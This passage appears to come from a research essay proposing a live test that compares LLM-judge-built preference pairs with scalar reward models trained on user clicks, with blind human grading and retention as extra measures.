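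### The missing comparison

No published live test appears to compare an LLM judge with a scalar reward model on the same clicks. Such a test is feasible, since Nie and colleagues ran a similar one comparing online DPO with GRPO. They trained both models from the same checkpoint and data, and engagement breadth was 1.52% higher with GRPO.

A similar test for judges would split users into three groups. The first would get a policy whose reward model learned from the raw clicks. The second would get a policy whose reward model learned from preference pairs that a judge built after filtering the same clicks. The third would get a policy trained without any reward from user feedback, which would show whether the clicks were worth using.

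The scalar model could be a strong competitor. Han and colleagues took a public set of preference pairs and randomly kept one answer from each, labelled good or bad. A scalar model trained on these single ratings ranked answers only about 3% less accurately than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap was marginal above 100,000 examples. The labels came from annotators' deliberate comparisons, so the experiment doesn't measure the benefit of removing users' mistakes. But it suggests that a company with plenty of clean ratings would gain little from converting them into pairs.

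The test would also need a measure other than clicks. People could grade a random sample of answers from each group for errors, flattery and general quality, without knowing which policy produced them. The company could also track how many users return over several months, though that would take far more users than a test of ratings.
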